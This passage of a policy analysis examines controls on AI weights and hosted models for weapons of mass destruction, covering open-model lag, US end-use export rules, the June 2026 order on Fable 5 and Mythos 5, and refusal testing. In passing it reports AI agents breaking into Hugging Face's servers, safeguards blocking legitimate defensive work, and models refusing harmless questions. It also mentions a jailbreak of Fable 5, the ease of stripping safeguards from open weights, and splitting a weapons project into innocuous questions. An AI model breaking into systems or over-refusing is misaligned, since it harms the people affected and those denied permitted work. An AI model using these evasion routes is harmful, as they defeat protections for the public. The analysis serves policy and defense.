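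Newer models leave the trend unclear. In October 2026 Epoch put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Yet Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. An open model can be ahead of the frontier in one kind of work and well behind in another, so a general lag of four months is only a rough guide to the lag for any particular weapon.

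### Whether the lag is the same in biology

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lag in months for biological weapons work. The closest evidence is comparisons at single points in time.

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it was about to release, by altering the model to bring out dangerous abilities and then testing it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), even the altered versions scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released nearly four months earlier, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. On tests of biological risk, the altered versions matched or slightly exceeded the best existing open models. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount to the biological capabilities already available.

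This was reasonable evidence about gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026. By April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had scored 152 on Epoch's index, compared with 147 for o3 and 141 for the larger version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's comparison also shows how a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even if a developer truthfully reports each time that its model adds little to what is already public.

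Some of CAISI's results suggest that the lag could be shorter in biology than in cyber work. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent, and three leading American models scored between 91 and 96. On a test of building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, and the same American models scored between 38 and 57. The science scores are all close to the maximum, so the test may not show differences between the models. Still, a weapons seeker who mainly needs correct answers to science questions would seem to lose less by using the free model than one who wants to attack computers.

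RAND has tested open-weight models on biosecurity. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says in an interview published by RAND that her team evaluated "a few different" models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap, and within the reach of many capable people. *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that all 21 of the leading open models in an international study led by the University of Waterloo could be modified to get around their safeguards.

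Guerra names no models or scores in the interview, so readers can't use "quite comparable" to estimate a delay in months. The phrase could mean that the open models would be nearly as useful to someone seeking weapons, or only that they did nearly as well on the tests. She describes such tests as snapshots because it is very hard to test the whole path from a question to an attack.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, with its safeguards in place, answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Since the weights are public, a determined user could remove the remaining refusals. Some developers are trying to train safeguards that survive tampering, but Guerra doubts that anyone can be sure of success.

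This evidence weakens the second premise for biology more than the general lag does. If free models are already close to the frontier in the relevant skills, withholding the frontier model removes only a small part of the help. There is even less evidence for chemical and nuclear weapons.

### How long a control delays a weapon

The lag is not the same as the delay that a control buys. Suppose that a seeker would have had the controlled weights on a certain day, and let *t* be the number of months after that day when each route gives it a model that is good enough. The delay is then the smallest of the four:

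*D* = min(*t*(download), *t*(theft), *t*(training), *t*(imitation)).

The calculation leaves out any route the seeker cannot take. A small group can usually only download a model, so *D* is the open-weight lag for the skill it needs. For a state that can steal the weights within a few weeks, *D* is a few weeks, however long the open-weight lag is. If a good enough model is already free to download, *D* is zero for everyone.

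In a hypothetical case, one weapons effort takes two months and another takes three years. The first might be a small group that already has a laboratory and materials, and the second a state that is building facilities. A closed model crosses a single dangerous threshold in month 0, and a free model crosses it four months later. Without a control, both efforts would have obtained the closed weights immediately. Neither can steal the weights or train its own model.

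| | Two-month effort | Three-year effort |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes without the control | Month 2 | Month 36 |
| Finishes with the control, if it needs the model from the start | Month 6 | Month 40 |
| Finishes with the control, if it needs the model only for the second half | Month 5 | Month 36 |

If a seeker has *s* months of other work before it needs the model, a lag of *L* months delays it by *L* − *s* months, or not at all if *s* is larger than *L*. The two-month effort always loses at least two months, because it finishes its other work before the free model arrives. A state that spends its first year on buildings and equipment may lose nothing, because the free model arrives before the state needs it.

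The control has no effect on a seeker who begins in month 5 or later, because that seeker can download the free model the day it starts. If such efforts began at a steady rate over ten years, the control would affect only those that began in the first four months, or about one in thirty.

The calculation changes if there is no single threshold and each new model adds more help. Suppose the best closed model's contribution to a group's chance of success grows by a quarter of a percentage point every month. A free model that stays four months behind then always contributes one percentage point less. In the earlier formula, *h* × (*p* − *b*), the difference *p* − *b* stays at one percentage point for as long as both models keep improving at this rate, and the control keeps lowering the chance of success even for groups that start years later.

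The two-month effort has to work throughout with a model four months behind the frontier. The three-year effort can switch to better free models as they come out. In month 36 it can use one as good as the frontier model of month 32, which is probably far better than the closed model the control withheld at the start. Even if it needs a stronger model at every stage, it cannot lose more than four months in total, because it could do each step four months later than planned, when the free models would be as good as the closed ones would have been.

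A moving frontier therefore makes a weight control look better, but the control only helps against weapons if more capable models keep giving more help with developing them. Once a model's advice is good enough that a group fails for other reasons, such as a lack of material or practical skill, a better model adds little. *p* and *b* then converge, even though the closed model is still ahead on every general test. After that point, the control is useful only for keeping an economic or military lead.

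There may also be several thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, and a control could provide a four-month delay after each one. If models crossed two thresholds in five years, the free models' lag would matter for eight of those sixty months.

Both versions of the example overstate the delay a control buys, because they assume that the seeker would otherwise have had the closed weights in month 0, and most seekers would not have. No government was enforcing a general license requirement for weights when Epoch measured its four-month lag. The lag existed because companies kept their best models closed to protect their business. A lone extremist in 2026 had to wait for the free model anyway, so an export control would not have lengthened the wait.

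The control adds delay only in narrower cases. A developer might otherwise have sent the weights to a customer who passed them on, or stored them in a foreign data center with poor security. A license with security conditions could prevent that. The control would matter more if a leading developer wanted to publish a frontier model, but the 2025 American rule exempted published weights. The weights usually stay out of reach, but seldom because of the control, so the third premise is only partly supported.

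### What a few months are worth

People who favor controls can accept most of this and still think a delay of a few months is worthwhile. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a company can use a closed model to find a flaw in its software and repair it within weeks. A four-month lag might therefore be long enough to fix many of the flaws that people would later find with an open model.

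Biological defenses take longer. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including better screening of people who buy dangerous materials, early warning of outbreaks and rapid response to them. Guerra et al. warn that some safeguards will take years to build, test and put into use. Four months is too short to build these safeguards, but it may be enough to adjust ones that already exist. For example, a government that tests a closed model and finds a new danger could tell DNA suppliers what to look for before a free model offers the same help.

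The lag is then useful mainly as a warning, and only to governments that have prepared. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that most dangerous thresholds in biology have not yet been crossed. If she is right, the limits of today's models still give governments time to build the defenses that take a long time to build, and controls on weights would add a few months after that.

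A delay can also help if it leads a group to give up or gives the police more time to find it. Small groups quarrel, run out of money and attract informers. But a group waiting for a free model may do little that anyone would notice, so extra months of waiting help investigators less than extra months of visible work. Investigators gain more from delaying a nuclear program, whose large facilities are easier to notice, but a model also matters least to such a program.

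Supporters of controls also argue, with some reason, that the lag may widen. Closed developers increasingly hold back their strongest models, and *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a newsletter essay on American policy options, notes that even Meta, once the strongest advocate of open release, has kept its most capable model closed. If Chinese companies did the same, a weapons seeker might have to wait years instead of months, and a control that prevented theft and careless transfers would then be worth much more.

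Chinese companies still publish their models, and China's draft rules of October 2026 would approve such releases automatically. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2026), calls for the United States to "go on offense" and directly weaken China's AI developers. That might lengthen the lag, which would help against terrorists who rely on Chinese open models. But the policy would target Chinese companies rather than control American weights, and it could fail if developers elsewhere published strong models instead.

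The evidence on whether the lag is growing or shrinking is mixed. In 2024 Epoch estimated the general lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, which is longer than the 2026 estimates. But its more comparable figures rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, a change too small to show that the lag will keep growing.

### The case for publishing weights

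In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the letter's main arguments. The companies acknowledge that open models have "real and distinct risks", but argue that these models make advanced AI more accessible and transparent, let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers.

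The companies had a recent example in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open-weight models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions of others. The AI safety researcher Papadatos calls this overstated in the same article, because attackers can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

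Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later Dario Amodei disputed the claim that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on free ones. Several signatories also have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents out computing power.

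The letter's argument about defense is stronger for software than for biology. A programmer can use an open model to find a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers. Human bodies can't be repaired that way, and a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture after it is designed. Open models may well speed up medical research, but defenders have to protect whole populations from an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

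*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, guesses that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons might cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, with great uncertainty. It still judges the benefits to be larger, because open models reduce the risk that humans later lose control of much more powerful AI. Its author would not actively campaign for releasing such models, however, because the deaths are likely and the benefits uncertain. Someone who worries less about losing control of AI, or doubts that open models help prevent it, would conclude from the same estimate that the deaths outweigh the benefits.

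Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course between prohibition and unrestricted release, in which developers publish a model only after showing that they can manage its risks. The tests would have to come before release, because nobody can recall published weights. Few developers are ready for that. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluating the particular risks of open weights, and most met none.

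## End-use controls and access to hosted models

A group that cannot get a closed model's weights may still be able to open an account and query the model. The fourth premise therefore depends largely on whether the provider identifies its customers.

Let *p* be the group's chance of completing a weapon with the frontier model, whether it holds the weights or uses an account, and let *f* be its chance with the best free model. Let *d* be the chance that the provider recognizes the group and closes its account before it gets useful help. Without the weights, the group's chance is

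*b* = (1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × *f*.

A weight control that holds with probability *h* then lowers the group's chance by

*h* × (*p* − *b*) = *h* × *d* × (*p* − *f*).

In the earlier invented example, the group had a 4 percent chance with the free model and 5 percent with the controlled weights, and the control held four times in five. It lowered the group's chance by 0.8 of a percentage point, but only because the group had no account. If the group can open one and the provider catches it half the time, the reduction is 0.4 of a point. If the provider never catches it, the reduction is zero. (The calculation leaves out refusals and filters, which can make an account less useful than the file even when the provider suspects nothing.)

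End-use controls require a provider of hosted models to cut off customers who are working on weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the government also controls model weights. Weight controls alone impose no such duty and give the provider no reason to look for these customers.

### What the American rules forbid

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules for goods, software and technology that have civilian uses. Sections 744.2 to 744.4 restrict what an exporter may send to weapons programs. These catch-all controls cover anything subject to the regulations, so the deletion of the weights entry in November 2026 did not affect them.

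Section 744.2, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the government's online eCFR, requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that someone will use the item, directly or indirectly, to research, build or test a nuclear explosive. The same applies to work on reactors and other facilities outside international inspection, and to enrichment and reprocessing even under inspection. Since fissile material is the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, the enrichment clause could matter more to an AI company than the one on explosives. The section exempts exports to a list of trusted countries.

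Section 744.3 does the same for missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* say the section covers items for rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers, for use in or by a specified group of countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, section 744.4, applies worldwide, with no exemption for trusted countries, and allows no license exceptions. Officials must refuse a license if they judge that the export would make a material contribution to a weapon. The wording seems to cover private groups as well as states, because it depends on how someone will use the item and doesn't require a government to be involved.

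Section 744.6 of the eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, covers more than exports. It bars American people and companies from providing "support" for such weapons work without a license. Support includes performing any contract or service that they know "may assist or benefit" the work. This test is easier to meet than the one for exports, which requires the exporter to know that the buyer *will* use the item in a weapons program. The ban on supporting chemical and biological weapons is again worldwide, while the bans for nuclear explosives and missiles depend on the country.

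According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), the power to restrict services comes from a part of the Export Control Reform Act that directs the president to control Americans' activities related to weapons of mass destruction. Officials can therefore forbid a service without showing that anything left the country.

### What a company has to know

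These rules depend on what the company knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* states in a footnote that knowledge "encompasses more than positive knowledge" and includes having reason to know. It is enough for a company to be aware that a prohibited use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoids finding out. But the rules don't presume that a company knows what a careful front company has hidden from it.

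Officials can make it harder for a company to plead ignorance by publishing warnings. For example, the bureau's May 2025 *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* warns about AI training for customers from China and other countries under arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that such guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge", even though it is not a regulation. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* adds that the bureau may be able to impute knowledge to cloud companies with customers from those countries.

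The statement concerned chips and computing services. A similar list of warning signs for customers of hosted models would cost little and give providers a reason to examine accounts they otherwise might not.

The government can also require a license without showing what an exporter knew, by sending the exporter an "is informed" letter. The bureau needs only to find an unacceptable risk that an export will end up in a weapons program. It can name a single customer, and it can give notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. A company that has received no letter must still obey the general rule.

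According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's overview of these provisions, a company that receives such a notice while goods are in transit must stop until it has a license. This power is less useful for a weight file, which can arrive in hours, than for a crate that spends three weeks at sea.

### A front company as the customer

Suppose an American AI company sells to a materials-testing firm in a third country and learns only several months later that the firm is a front for a laboratory that makes chemical weapons for a sanctioned state. Sanctions law may also forbid the sale, but the result under the end-use rules depends heavily on what the company provided.

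| | Weights | Hosted access | An answer with controlled technical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | The model file | Questions and answers | Technology that a control list describes |
| Main provision | Section 744.4 | Section 744.6 | The license requirement for that technology |
| Does liability depend on knowing about the weapons work? | Yes | Yes | No, for civil penalties |
| What the company can still stop | Updates and technical help | All further use of the account | Further answers |

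If the company sent the weights before it had any reason to suspect the firm, it probably broke none of the end-use rules. After the discovery, it is not allowed to help the laboratory run the old model, or to send an update or a newer model without a license. Officials would almost certainly refuse that license. Even if the company complies fully from then on, the laboratory will still have a working model.

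With hosted access, the laboratory never receives the model weights. The company supplies a service under a contract, and once it knows whom it is serving, section 744.6 appears to forbid it to continue, whether or not access to a model counts as an export. When the company closes the account, the laboratory keeps the answers it already has but gets no more. The laboratory may try again under another name, and whether it regains access then depends on the company's identity checks and monitoring.

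An account on a hosted model therefore gives a weapons seeker less than a copy of the weights does, even if the answers are identical, because the provider can close the account when it learns of its mistake. This is the best support that end-use law offers for the fourth premise. But the difference matters only if someone discovers the front company while the laboratory still needs the model, and a laboratory with a few questions could finish within a week.

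More officials would share responsibility for controlling help to a nuclear program. Section 744.6 covers help with nuclear explosives but does not explicitly cover help with enrichment. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Nexus* assigns assistance to foreign atomic energy activities to that department, under separate rules. An AI company whose customer asked about centrifuges would therefore have to check that department's rules first.

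### When the answer is the export

A company that hosts an AI model may break export law even if it knows nothing about the laboratory using it. Control lists cover technical information as well as equipment, and whether an exporter needs a license for listed information depends mainly on its content and on who receives it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the same rule applies to information from an AI model as to an engineer's drawing. On this view, sending the model's answer abroad is an export even if the weights stay in the country.

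If a hosted model's answer counts as an export, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what protections to use. The user receives the answer, so the user cannot be the exporter. Civil penalties for export violations do not require intent or knowledge, so the company may still be liable if a user tricks the model into giving a forbidden answer.

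Testing by the Law Reform Institute suggests that the problem already exists. Working with a specialist in the State Department's rules for military technology, the institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without using jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so it could not confirm that they were correct. It also did not disclose which categories it tested. The results therefore provide little evidence about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in particular.

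Developers could reply that their models learned from public sources, and that export rules exclude published information. Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into information that no publication contains, and that a private answer to one user isn't a publication. These arguments are reasonable for a new missile part design, but weaker for a novice who wants a clear explanation of a published method. Controls on technical data might not cover advice that only corrects mistakes like those made in the 2025 laboratory trial.

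Compliance would be difficult in any case. The same answer may need no license for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about their nationality and location. An expert can take hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, while a model answers in seconds. A company that blocked everything that might be controlled would ruin the model for ordinary engineering and research.

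Just Security recommends that officials set strict expectations for the most sensitive fields and looser ones elsewhere, and consider what foreign models already provide. For weapons of mass destruction, that would mean a short list of subjects on which companies must be especially careful. Officials have published no such authoritative guidance, according to Just Security, so a company that wants to comply has to guess where the limits are.

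### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department first used an "is informed" letter to restrict AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. The National Law Review explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some safeguards lifted and was available to far fewer customers.

Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.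 Anthropic, however, said the flaw was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or give it to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the company faced prosecution if it disobeyed.

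Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included, but kept its older models available. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but objected that this order had not followed a transparent legal process.

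On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If other models did, the order would fail the second premise for cyber weapons, because anyone barred from Fable 5 could use those models instead.

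The department lifted its restrictions in two steps, ending the episode after 18 days. In a second letter, dated 26 June and described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept Fable 5 under restriction and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, Miller reports, the administration lifted the limits on both models after a Commerce Department review.

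Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mondaq. The first was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second was section 744.22, which covers the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. He did not rely on the nuclear, missile or chemical and biological provisions.

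The choice is striking because officials could have cited the danger of chemical or biological weapons by quoting Anthropic's own system card for Mythos 5, published that month. The chemical and biological provision also applies worldwide, so it would have suited a worldwide license requirement better than a provision tied to particular countries. Perhaps officials had no evidence of diversion to such weapons, or didn't consider the question. The reported concern was cyberattacks, and we can infer little from the order about how the administration judged the danger from biological weapons.

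The order does show that the government can use end-use law to cut off everyone's access to a hosted model within a day, without a list entry or a public rulemaking. That could be valuable if officials learned that a particular weapons program was getting help from a model, though the order would not have worked on an open-weight model.

There is no public evidence that any weapons seeker had been using the models or lost access to them in June, so the order is not a test of whether end-use controls stop weapons programs. Officials did not have to identify a hidden customer, which is the difficult part of enforcing such controls.

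### What the order cost

Many companies had built the two models into their own products. The National Law Review warned that a license requirement could apply to automated requests as well as to people logging in, and that software used by a foreign employee might need changes. Axios reported that allied countries also lost tools they had been using for cyber defense.

The restriction on foreign staff could have been self-defeating. Rozenshtein observes that it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from the model whose safeguards they needed to repair. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American AI companies reaches 70 percent.

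Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the shutdown's lasting damage was to trust. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could run regardless of borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls." The order may have prompted Z.ai's slogan, but the company must have begun training the model long before, so the order can't explain the release itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rising use of Chinese models, but that rise began in 2024, so it is weak evidence of the effect of an order in June 2026. Still, a foreign company that has seen a model withdrawn on a Friday evening has good reason to keep an alternative ready.

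The order could weaken a barrier against weapons of mass destruction by driving customers to open models. The developers of those models would then earn more and have more reason to publish stronger ones, which people seeking weapons could also download.

Most of these problems came from the order's breadth. The letter covered every foreign person because officials were worried about what the model could do, whoever used it. If the letter had named only one suspected front company, Anthropic would have lost one customer and no one else would have been affected.

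### Whether access is an export

Commerce could cut off ordinary users only by treating the use of a model on Anthropic's computers as an export of the model. Rozenshtein explains that a control on weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees with access to them. A control on dangerous answers would have left the models available for everything else. Neither control would have required Anthropic to bar all foreign users.

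Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues in detail against the department's reading. Under the regulations, a deemed export to a foreign person inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. A user who types a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release. Mondaq adds that companies have long relied on the bureau's earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software is outside its export controls.

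Congress seems to have shared that understanding. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had power over remote access. This evidence is not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that officials already claim.

Commerce could argue that enough access to a hosted model amounts to a transfer of its weights, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer generates from source code and can run. An expert can sometimes laboriously recover something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If sharing object code doesn't count as releasing the source code, it is hard to see why sharing a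 model's answers should count as releasing its weights.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that each answer might itself be controlled technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user does receive the answer. But it fits the June order badly. Lutnick restricted whole models, even though most of their answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and he named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone make.

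The department's position is more persuasive as policy than as a reading of the regulations. Reddie points out that foreign users can get a model's capability without the model leaving the country, and a foreign laboratory may care only about the capability. But officials who want to require a license for all foreign use of a model should probably get that power from Congress. Sanctions law may not be an easier route. It already restricts some cloud services for Russia, but the Harvard essay notes that Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

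Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The administration lifted the restrictions a week later, which may make the case moot and leave the question unsettled for now.

For weapons of mass destruction, the dispute over what counts as an "export" mainly determines whether the government can demand a license in advance for customers it knows nothing about. Section 744.6 already covers services, so a company that knows it is helping a weapons laboratory has to stop even if its service is not an export. The bureau can also tell an American company that a particular activity "could involve" such support and therefore needs a license. Nobody seems to have tested this reading on a hosted model, but it follows the text much more closely than the June order did.

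### How well end-use controls fit the problem

End-use controls avoid several problems of the 2025 weights entry. They have no threshold, so they apply to small closed biological models as well as frontier models. A buyer with ordinary purposes needs no license, so the controls burden developers and allies far less than a worldwide license requirement would. On the fifth premise, they are the strongest alternative to weight controls.

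End-use controls also cover cases that a weight control misses. In the hypothetical case, an entry for frontier weights would not have affected the laboratory's account, but section 744.6 required the company to close the account once the company learned the truth.

It is hard to find out who is really using a model and why. Front companies are set up to look ordinary, and smaller weapons efforts leave fewer signs. A shipment of centrifuge parts leaves a trail, but Just Security notes that a person who questions a public model leaves very little evidence that outsiders can find. Most of that evidence is in the provider's own records, so the government depends on the provider to identify its most dangerous customers.

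Reddie worries that this makes companies gatekeepers for strategically important technology despite their strong commercial incentives. A provider that checks its customers closely may lose honest ones who value their privacy, while the law punishes it only for what it knew or should have known. Some companies will therefore check less carefully than the government would like. Published warning signs would help, as would intelligence from the government, which may know that a firm is a front when the provider cannot find out.

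Nationality is a poor substitute for this information. Almost all of the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 must have had nothing to do with weapons, and an order limited to foreign persons does not block a domestic terrorist's access. The June shutdown also cut off Americans, but only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users.

American law also has limited force abroad. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, the ban on support applies to Americans and American companies "wherever located." It generally does not cover a foreign provider that runs its own model on its own computers. Resolution 1540 requires other governments to outlaw such help to terrorists, but someone seeking weapons can still choose a provider in a country that carries out this duty poorly.

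Nobody can undo a transfer of weights, so the company or the government has to recognize a buyer working for a weapons program before the transfer. A provider can cut off hosted access after it begins, so discovering the user in the third month of a three-year program may still deny the program most of the help. End-use controls therefore work best alongside something that keeps the weights on the provider's computers, as commercial secrecy usually does.

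### What remains once weights are public

Once a model's weights are published, the provider cannot stop someone from using them by closing an account. The usual exemption for published technology also generally puts the weights outside the end-use rules on exports, even if a weapons laboratory's purpose in downloading them is obvious.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A useful chokepoint would have to be something that a weapons seeker still needs after obtaining the weights and must get from a supplier the law can reach. US rules already cover a few candidates.

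Export controls still cover expert help with published models, because the exclusion for published information does not limit the general ban on support in section 744.6. An American engineer who retrains a free model for a foreign chemical weapons laboratory therefore needs a license, even though the laboratory could have downloaded the model itself. An American company that runs the model for the laboratory on rented computers seems to need one too. This requirement could hinder a state that lacks skilled staff, but it will not stop a state that has its own engineers or a small group satisfied with the unmodified model.

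Computing power is a chokepoint only for large models. Running Kimi K3 takes about 35 chips, by the rough estimate given earlier, far fewer than the roughly 750 at which the November 2026 chip-access rule begins to apply. Section 744.6 would require a cloud company to refuse a customer renting those chips if it learned what the customer was doing, but a rental that small is unlikely to attract attention.

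End-use controls also cover materials and equipment, as they always have. A supplier that knows its centrifuge parts or precursors are meant for a weapons program needs a license, whether or not an AI model helped draw up the order. These controls are most effective against nuclear weapons, where AI advice adds least. They are least effective against biological weapons, because a buyer can give an ordinary reason for wanting the equipment.

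## Safeguards built into models and services

End-use controls fail when nobody has recognized that a user is seeking weapons of mass destruction. Safeguards in a model, or in the service that runs it, can still work in that case because they respond to what a user asks for as well as to who the user is. These safeguards vary greatly in strength between developers, and most stop working when someone else gets the weights.

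### Two places for a safeguard

Some safeguards are part of the service rather than the model. The most important is the filter, or classifier, a separate AI program that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. The developer can retrain a filter without changing the model. Providers also monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations, because someone can divide a weapons project into questions that each seem harmless. Human investigators then examine the suspicious accounts. Identity checks let a provider set different limits for different users. In a "trusted access" program, for example, the provider loosens the filters for researchers after verifying that they work for a legitimate institution.

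Other safeguards are in the weights. In refusal training, developers train the model to decline dangerous requests even without a filter, although it still has the knowledge. Developers can go further by removing dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns from them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classes this as "capability limitation" and describes it as common for language models and increasingly common for biological design tools. In unlearning, developers try to erase knowledge after training. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later retraining toward dangerous uses slow and expensive.

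Filters, monitoring and identity checks run on the provider's computers, so they don't apply to a thief who has copied the weights. Safeguards built into the weights are copied too, but the thief can work on removing them unmonitored for as long as it takes.

Experts recommend both kinds. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) compared proposed defenses against AI-enabled biological threats by how practical and effective they expected each to be. Their seven priorities include information removal, filters for biological design tools, and screening the records behind a DNA order before anyone makes the DNA. These judgments are forecasts, and there is little evidence to check them against. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report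 from the AI governance research center GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### How often models refuse

The broadest public comparison of how AI models refuse biology requests is SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. In 398 of them, the user asks for information that the researchers think a model should not give the general public. A model should answer the other 144, which are about ordinary biology or are harmless but close to a dangerous subject. Each model received every prompt ten times. The researchers counted a request as refused if the provider's own filter blocked it. Otherwise, three smaller AI models judged by majority vote whether the response contained the requested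 information.

Models refused between 5.6 percent of risky prompts, for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, and 96.4 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss refused the most, at 47.1 percent, and GLM-5.2 refused 33.4 percent. Nearly all the models were weak on the same subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons, and most of the 52 answered every question on it.

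Caution leads models to refuse some harmless questions, but this downside is fairly small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98 percent. Its mistaken refusals were mostly on questions close to dangerous subjects, so they would hinder a virologist much more than a student of ordinary cell biology.

Between two test runs a few weeks apart, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent as Google began blocking requests at the service level, and it still answered nearly as many harmless prompts. Over the same period, refusals fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2 to 68.0 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20. A provider can therefore strengthen a service's safeguards within weeks without retraining the model, but safeguards can also weaken in that time. A government that relied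 on a single test before release could have badly outdated results a month later.

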